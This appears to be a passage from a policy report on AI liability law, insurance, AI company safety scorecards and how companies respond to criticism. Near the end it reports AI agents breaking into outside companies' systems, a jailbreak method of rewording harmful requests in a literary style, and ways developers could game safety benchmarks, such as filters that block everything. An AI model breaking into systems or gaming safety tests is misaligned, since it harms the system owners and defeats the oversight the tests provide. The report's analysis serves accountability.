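Courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible when the harm is easy to identify. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). The largest payment has been for copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, for downloading pirated copies. Although the victims were outsiders, American copyright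 law gave them an unusual advantage by letting owners claim set damages for each work without proving how much they lost. Someone harmed by a cyberattack has to prove both the loss and its cause.

Lawsuits may also make companies less open. VandeHei and Allen point out that product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee the harm, so a developer that warns honestly about its models creates evidence against itself. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour. A developer could argue in court that its warnings show it took the risk seriously, but writing less down may still be the safest legal course. That would weaken every incentive that depends on outsiders knowing what the company did.

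### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that high costs, and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, had left it short of cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and emphasizes development costs. The case is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits can destroy an AI company, but it shows what claimants face when a company fails for any reason.

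A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. Families with unpaid claims have to join its other creditors, and lenders with security over its assets get paid first. Even if all creditors ranked equally and there were no legal fees, selling the assets for $20 million would pay at most 40 cents for each dollar of a $50 million debt. Another $50 million in injury claims would reduce that to 20 cents. Other bidders could raise the price, and insurance might cover some claims. But the buyer of a bankrupt company's assets can usually take them free of old claims, so a new owner may keep offering the product without owing the families anything.

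Claimants may recover more money if they can also sue a solvent co-defendant. Families who sued Character.AI also sued Google because it had hired the company's founders in 2024 and paid to license its technology. Victims of a company without such a partner could recover very little.

### What the law says in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim without proving that the maker was careless, though they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

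The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital or software company that suffers a cyberattack would have to rely on other laws. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so each country's ordinary law of negligence still governs many claims.

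American courts will probably apply negligence to most AI accidents too. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that judges were unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they saw AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and the industry is still working out what careful practice looks like. Anat Lior, also a law professor, thinks claimants could sometimes show carelessness without understanding the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something went wrong without examining the car's code.

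There are several proposals to change American law:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
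- Other senators have discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- A Rhode Island bill would presume that an AI had whatever state of mind a claim requires, unless the defendant proved otherwise. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* notes that intent is hard enough to prove when the defendant is human.

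The Senate draft with the duty of care would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Since most American liability law is state law, the wording of that override could matter as much to injured people as the new duty.

### The case for strict liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, became unusual supporters of liability in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. They argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). They were not necessarily asking for strict liability. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes or how careful its developer has to be.

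Supporters of strict liability compare advanced AI with blasting, where debris may land in the wrong place even if everybody takes care. American courts already make people who carry out such "ultrahazardous" activities pay regardless of fault. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that safeguards can likewise reduce but not eliminate the risk AI poses to computer systems. Strict liability would also spare juries from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care meant. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical injury and damage, so they might refuse to extend it to stolen data.

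The most detailed proposal is a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It would make developers of the largest AI models strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion of property damage. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Businesses that only use the models would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

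Kahn (2026) warns in the Fortune article *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that strict liability might not work, and that it could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

The judgment-proof problem is a strong reason to think liability might not work, and the model bill does little about it. The bill applies only to disasters, which developers are least able to pay for, and its key provisions don't require them to carry insurance. To address this problem, Weil proposes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies be charged for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took.

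Suppose a flaw causes a $5 million accident in one release out of ten and a $100 billion catastrophe in one out of 1,000. The developer could pay only $20 billion, so it ignores the other $80 billion, which amounts to an expected $80 million per release (a thousandth of $80 billion). If courts awarded $800 million in punitive damages for each small accident, the developer would expect to pay that missing $80 million per release (a tenth of $800 million) and would have a reason to fix the flaw.

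Current American law is an obstacle to such an award. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct and that no court has based them on injuries that never happened. The award in this example is also 160 times the actual harm, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the harm or more are constitutional. The plaintiff would also have to persuade a jury that the chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 rather than one in a million, a difference that would change the award by a factor of 1,000.

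Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and after that they cannot monitor users or repair or withdraw the model. They may also earn nothing from the people whose misuse they would have to pay for. The Future of Life Institute's bill would keep them liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. Some developers would probably stop publishing weights, just as chemical companies stopped supplying implant makers, and a developer with no assets in the United States could ignore the law.

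Legal scholars have replied that free products can still hurt people. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares the case for exempting open models with an old, discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. If publishing weights makes a catastrophe more likely, a law that discourages publication is working as intended. Open models that mostly help researchers and small businesses are harder cases, because their developers can't charge for those benefits to cover the added risk.

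Kahn's point about customers' businesses follows from who controls the precautions. If a developer had to pay for whatever went wrong with a hospital's AI system, it might refuse to sell to the hospital and instead offer its own medical service, where it could supervise the model and keep the profit. The institute's bill would strengthen this motive by exempting the hospital from liability, which would also give the hospital less reason to use the model carefully. Porcaro's version, which might hold hosting companies and users jointly liable, avoids some of these problems. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* adds that the chain of responsibility is usually short, because nearly everyone uses a model through its developer's website or app.

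Full liability might be too much even if developers could pay. In October 2026 the economist Joshua Gans published a model in which AI providers sell the same service to ordinary users, attackers and defenders. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) reproduces his summary. In the model, compensation weakens defence and so raises attackers' profits, presumably because a target that expects to recover its losses spends less on protecting itself. Liability also raises prices, which shuts out some productive users. In one version of the model, a monopoly provider should bear part of the cost of attacks but never all of it.

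Some supporters of liability worry that it will become an excuse to avoid regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants companies to pay for the damage they cause but objects to using this as an argument against safety rules. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that, if forced to choose, the United States should probably prefer regulation for frontier AI and rely on lawsuits until regulation is in place.

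### Insurers as private inspectors

Insurance could turn the distant risk of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to inspect its customers. It can charge careful companies less, require an audit, exclude dangerous activities from coverage or refuse to insure a company at all.

In the earlier example, full cover for a $2 billion accident under strict liability would cost about $60 million without the extra testing and $20 million with it, ignoring the insurer's profit and expenses. If the insurer can verify the testing, the developer can spend $20 million on it and save $40 million on the premium. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is the same either way, and an insured developer has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, a problem economists call moral hazard.

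The insurer also needs enough of its own money at stake. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. An insurer with that limit would save only 2% × $300 million = $6 million if the developer did the testing, so the insurer could not afford a discount large enough to pay for the tests.

According to CSIS, no frontier developer can buy enough insurance to cover the claims it faces. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times OpenAI's reported coverage limit, and Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, which would help them set money aside but would not subject them to outside inspection.

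Other businesses are losing cover they had assumed was included. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. An exclusion proposed by W.R. Berkley would apply to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026, and in July the organisation that drafts such clauses confirmed that it was working on another for AI agents. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. Product and general liability policies still commonly cover physical injury and property damage from faulty AI.

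A few specialist insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re will pay if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. These insurers can ask detailed questions about a customer's safeguards, but their coverage limits are far too low to influence a frontier developer much.

Insurers have two main reasons for caution. They have little data, and past losses from AI errors and misuse range from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to hundreds of millions or more. They also fear that one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of their customers at once. Insurers normally use premiums from customers who have no losses to pay those who do, but that fails if everyone has the same loss at once.

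### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Evidence from petrol stations suggests that insurance can reduce harm when its price depends on risk. In Michigan, a state fund used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and it charged owners the same regardless of how risky their tanks were. When the fund closed, owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old and risky tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, compared Michigan with a neighbouring state that kept its fund and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

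Requiring insurance or a bond can also reduce the judgment-proof problem. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond, a guarantee that money would be available if they failed to clean up their wells. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that about 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution problems then fell sharply among the small producers that the rule affected most.

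Cyber insurance, the closest comparison with AI, has a worse record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded, as CSIS reports, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and did not consistently enforce their requirements. By reimbursing ransom payments, insurers may have helped to finance more attacks. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, insurers during the 2008 financial crisis guaranteed complex mortgage products that they didn't understand, which made those products more attractive to investors.

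Insurers can easily check a fuel tank's age and construction, and tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous. Frontier AI risks, like cyber risks, are harder to assess, and developers sometimes restrict access to their most capable models. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent organisations to verify companies' safeguards, which would give insurers some of the information they lack.

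Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory insurance modelled on nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator must buy private cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to the excess. This gives them another reason to care about one another's safety. CSIS doubts that the scheme would transfer easily, because reactors are few and stay in one place, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A strict requirement might also stop frontier AI development, since nobody sells enough cover. Price-Anderson avoided that outcome for nuclear power by capping the industry's liability, now at roughly $16 billion per accident, and leaving Congress to decide who pays for anything beyond it.

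## Public scorecards of AI companies, edition by edition

Like insurers, customers, job applicants, investors and legislators want to know which AI developers are careful, but few of them have the time or expertise to read a developer's technical documents. Scorecards give them grades they can use instead. Two organisations have now graded the leading AI companies several times, so we can look at what the companies did after seeing their grades.

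### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the model bill on strict liability, published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and has published three more since. The latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- *Risk assessment*: whether the company tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test a model before release
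- *Current harms*: results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- *Safety frameworks*: how well the company's frontier safety framework identifies risks and says what it will do about them
- *Existential safety*: plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- *Governance and accountability*: company structure and protection for whistleblowers
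- *Information sharing*: how much the company publishes about its models, incidents and lobbying

The institute's staff gather public evidence on every indicator. They also send companies a questionnaire (35 questions in 2026) about things companies rarely publish, such as how they handle internal complaints. A panel of outside experts then reads the evidence, and each expert gives the companies letter grades in the domains that expert knows best. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

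Each letter grade stands for a number, as at American universities. An A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Reviewers grade against fixed standards, so every company could fail.

### Four editions of grades

The table combines the July 2026 grades with those from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). A dash means the edition did not include the company.

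| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
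| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The average score for the six companies in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling slightly to 1.63. Much of this movement could have come from changes in the index rather than from a year of progress followed by a small setback.

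The biggest rise came between the first two editions, when the method also changed most. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and the questionnaire from 85 questions to 34. It also replaced the "transparency and communication" domain, which in 2024 covered matters such as lobbying, testimony to policymakers and executives' statements about catastrophic risk. In the new domain, "information sharing", companies earned credit for publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot) and documents describing how a model should behave.

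Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from D+ to A-, OpenAI's from D- to B and Google DeepMind's from D to B. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the higher grade contributed roughly 0.4 of Anthropic's 0.51-point overall gain. The domain also accounts for about half of OpenAI's rise. Google DeepMind gained about 0.3 from this domain but only 0.21 overall, so its average in the other five fell.

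The reviewers changed too. The four panels had seven, six, eight and seven members, and only four people sat on all of them. Suppose four experts grade a domain, and one who would have given a company a B is replaced by one who gives it a D. The company's score in that domain falls by 0.5 and its overall score by 0.08. None of the top three companies' overall scores moved that much between December 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI's fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3 and lower its grade from C+ to C.

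DeepSeek's grades suggest that even larger changes in score can mean little. Its score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, although it never published a safety framework or answered the questionnaire. In December 2025 the reviewers could consult an explanation of Chinese AI regulation, which may have made them more lenient. The index is therefore better at separating the leaders from the stragglers than at showing whether a company has improved. The gap between those two groups has persisted through every change of method.

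### What companies did after being graded

Changes in individual graded items are more informative than overall scores because readers can ask when each change happened and what else could have caused it.

The clearest response to the scorecards was that more companies answered the questionnaire. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. None of the six commented to TIME on their grades. OpenAI then answered the questionnaire for the July 2025 edition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for December 2025, and Meta for July 2026. In the institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency".

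No law required these answers, so the index probably prompted them. But answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and the index grades companies partly on whether they do it. In 2024 a company that ignored the questionnaire lost one grade step in one domain, or about 0.05 overall. The penalty was so small that companies may have answered more to avoid looking uncooperative than to protect their grade. xAI stopped answering in 2026 despite these incentives.

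The index's effect on whistleblowing policies is harder to judge. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and it had done so after journalists exposed restrictive clauses in its agreements with staff. The institute urged the others to publish theirs. Anthropic shared details in the next questionnaire and promised a public version, which it had published by the July 2026 edition. This timing is consistent with the index having helped, but Anthropic also had a legal reason to put its procedures in order, because California had adopted SB 53, which protects employees who report violations, in September 2025.

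A published policy does not guarantee that staff can speak freely. Meta's policy received reasonable marks in July 2026, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company. They also noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

The index deserves little credit for new safety frameworks. All six companies in the first edition had already promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before they received any grades, and Meta and xAI followed during 2025. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework. Z.ai is the most useful case for judging the index's effect, because it made the same promise but faced less legal pressure. It still had not published a framework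 in July 2026, after being marked down in three earlier editions.

More demanding practices have hardly improved. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only human uplift trials of biological risk, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when an AI helps them. A year later, reviewers found that no company had run such a trial on the models in the index. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. The institute had also asked all the companies for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the advanced AI they hoped to build. In 2026 reviewers still found no explicit strategy at any of the top three companies.

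A company's grade can rise while its commitments weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development by the time of the July 2026 edition. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Yet the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B-, because reviewers also judged the framework the most detailed.

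### Stanford's transparency scores

The other repeated scorecard, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored companies on how much they disclosed about their models rather than on safety. Researchers at Stanford and other universities chose 100 indicators, covering topics from training data to the effects on users. Their stated aim was to encourage developers to share more. A company earns a point for each indicator it satisfies, so it could get full marks by openly describing dangerous practices.

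| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The first edition used only what companies had already made public. For the second, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include new information. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Some of these disclosures were easy to make, such as confirming that a company hadn't hired people to create training data. But several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. This is good evidence that a scorecard can get companies to release information, since they made the disclosures in reports written for it.

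Most of the gain had disappeared by the third edition. New companies account for part of the fall, because xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below average. But returning companies did worse too:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The researchers had also rewritten the indicators, often to ask for more specific information, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports this time, and companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher. Neither explanation accounts for AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld the same figures in 2025. Some companies evidently treated disclosure as a one-off effort that they could abandon without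 much damage.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 rankings. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a humiliating rank but gain little from a very good one. If that is right, publicity pushes companies to meet a minimum standard but doesn't encourage them to go far beyond it.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Corporate customers may demand more information than ordinary users do, which fits the market evidence that companies respond to the people who pay them. These three may also find it easier to be open because they have fewer secrets worth protecting from the leading developers.

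Wan and colleagues report that the index also contributed to the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. If so, its most lasting effect may be on companies that never cared about their score, because the Act now requires them to disclose some of the same information.

### Named and unnamed companies: Gender Shades

Neither index has a control group, because the researchers did not leave some leading developers ungraded for comparison. The closest thing to such a test comes from an older technology.

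In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their study, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. Software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017, and newspapers reported them in February 2018, naming the companies.

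*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Errors in May 2017 | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |

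All three named companies had released new versions of their software within about seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's software still misjudged 31 per cent of these women and Kairos's 23 per cent. The researchers had not given anyone the photographs, so the named companies could not have trained their software on them.

The comparison is weakened by the lack of 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point, or hardly at all. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original study. Still, three companies fixing the same fault within months of the same announcement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

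Amazon updated its software after researchers named it too. But *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's software treated different groups more equally at guessing gender, the task for which both companies had been publicly criticised, than at other tasks. The companies may have fixed the fault that outsiders measured and left similar ones alone.

Error rates are also unusually easy to improve under pressure. Anyone with an account could test the software without its maker's permission, and the result was a number that a newspaper could print. The companies could fix the problem mainly with better data, which also improved the product for their customers. By contrast, outsiders can't see whether a developer delayed an AI model to investigate a worrying test result, and there is no agreed standard for how long it should have waited. A delay also reduces sales. The success of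 Gender Shades is therefore encouraging for faults that outsiders can measure and customers want fixed, but it is much weaker evidence that scorecards can make companies develop AI more carefully.

### Ranking models instead of companies

Newer rankings test AI models directly, in an attempt to regain the advantages of Gender Shades. A company whose model helps someone plan an attack cannot earn a good result by publishing a policy.

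Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones on similar subjects. It combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own, which checks whether refusals hold when the user tries common tricks. The score gives more weight to refusals than to helpful answers. If refusals counted for two-thirds, for example, a model that refused everything would get 67 out of 100, while one that responded correctly to 95 per cent of both kinds of request would get 95.

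The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response, and does not yet cover deception or harmful use of software tools. Those omissions make the scores easier to defend but exclude some of the behaviour that matters most in AI agents. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a separate tracker, which does look at agents, found large differences between leading models, with open models doing worst.

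*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. In July 2026 the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The same month, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. Both results may be right, because a company can test its models thoroughly for dangerous abilities and still release one with weak safeguards.

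A developer could improve its score on such tests in several ways without making its model safer:

- It could train the model on the public questions, or on close imitations of them.
- It could add a filter that recognises the usual wording of harmful requests. Rewriting such requests in the style of literature and other humanities texts raised the success rate of attacks from about 4 to 56 per cent across 31 leading models, so good results on familiar wording can hide serious weaknesses.
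- It could exploit the scoring rules. One of the public tests is FORTRESS, which Scale Labs runs with 500 harmless requests. If a provider's filter blocks a harmful request, the model gets a perfect harm score for it, but a blocked harmless request does not count as a refusal. A filter that blocked everything would therefore produce perfect scores and a useless product. Artificial Analysis uses an adapted version, which may have closed this gap.

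Tests also become less informative over time. The Future of Life Institute uses Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark to grade current harms. A Stanford laboratory's catalogue marks two of the benchmark's components as saturated, meaning they no longer separate good models from better ones (AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* and AIMS's *XSTest*). Replacing them would keep the ranking useful but make editions harder to compare.

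Even a perfect test of released models would miss what happens inside a laboratory. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's models on 16 July 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). Little more than a week earlier, the AI Safety Index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its reviewers had noticed part of the problem, pointing out that outside testers finished examining OpenAI's model only after the company had used it widely in-house.

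### Who supplies the information?

The AI Safety Index relies mostly on what companies choose to publish or put in the questionnaire, whereas OSHA's press releases relied on inspectors who had walked through the workplace. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic's own website as evidence of whether Anthropic stored the results of testers' experiments.

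Honest reporting can also lower a company's grade. If one developer reveals that its model misbehaved in a test and another never runs the test, reviewers have more to criticise at the first. The index reduces this problem by giving credit for openness, but a developer can then gain by publishing a lot about easy tests. Low grades for secretive companies are also ambiguous, because outsiders may be unable to tell poor safety from poor disclosure.

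The graders have interests as well. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for binding rules, and its president, Max Tegmark, presented the July 2025 grades as proof that self-regulation "simply isn't working". High grades would have weakened that argument. Several reviewers also lead or founded advocacy groups. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is more a political position than a safety practice. But the institute publishes its evidence, so a company that thinks its grade is unfair can point to any mistakes.

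Other graders have ties to the industry. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its supporters include AI21 and other companies that build models. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. The team had already finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work. Such ties are hard to avoid because AI companies often want to hire the people who know enough to grade them.

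Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scorecards draw on each other's work. The first AI Safety Index used Stanford's transparency score as one of its indicators, and the 2026 edition uses evidence from SaferAI, which publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks.

Outside testers could supply better evidence, but developers generally decide who gets access and on what terms. Reviewers of the 2026 index noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. Paid testers, even honest ones, may know that a harsh report could lose them future work. For this reason, the latest questionnaire asks companies about their financial and other ties to each tester.

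Two developers went further in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR would get access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports themselves. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), called these evaluators "somewhat embedded".

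These arrangements address the index's criticism about independent review, but the index was probably not the main cause. They also followed the July break-ins and the start of European enforcement in August, which both gave the companies stronger reasons to show that outsiders were watching.

Embedded evaluators can check things that no questionnaire could, such as whether staff ignored a warning before a release. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. In that respect, METR is more like the nuclear industry's inspectors before the NRC became involved, except that the public can read METR's reports.

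The limits on publication matter most when a report is damaging. A developer has good reason to redact details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. Delay can weaken even an unredacted report. OpenAI and Anthropic now release new models every few months, so a report published three months late may describe a model that customers have already replaced.

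## Case record: how AI companies have answered praise and criticism

Scorecards appear once or twice a year, but a journalist or campaigner can expose a particular practice at any time. When we know the date of the exposure, we can look at what the company did next, how long that took, whether the change lasted and what else might have caused it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

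Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. On 22 May, Vox published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the threat. A day later, less than a week after the episode began, OpenAI started telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and that it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

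The change affected what people could say. On 4 June eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. The story also seems to have influenced OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that summer that the company had been removing similar clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. This is the kind of general deterrence Johnson found among neighbouring employers, although Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement two years later.

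OpenAI had other reasons to give way. Two leaders of its safety research had resigned that week, so it needed to reassure the staff who remained. American securities law also restricts agreements that discourage people from reporting misconduct to regulators. OpenAI gave up little, because by its own account it had never enforced the clause.

OpenAI has not publicly brought the clause back, but ending it did little for current employees, who can still lose their jobs. Drawing on experience of helping AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings show the risks of self-regulation.

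### Late safety documents at Google and xAI

Developers usually release a new model with a model card, which describes what the model can do, how they tested it and what risks remain. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Reporters pointed out that Google had promised governments it would publish this kind of information. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card once the model was generally available.

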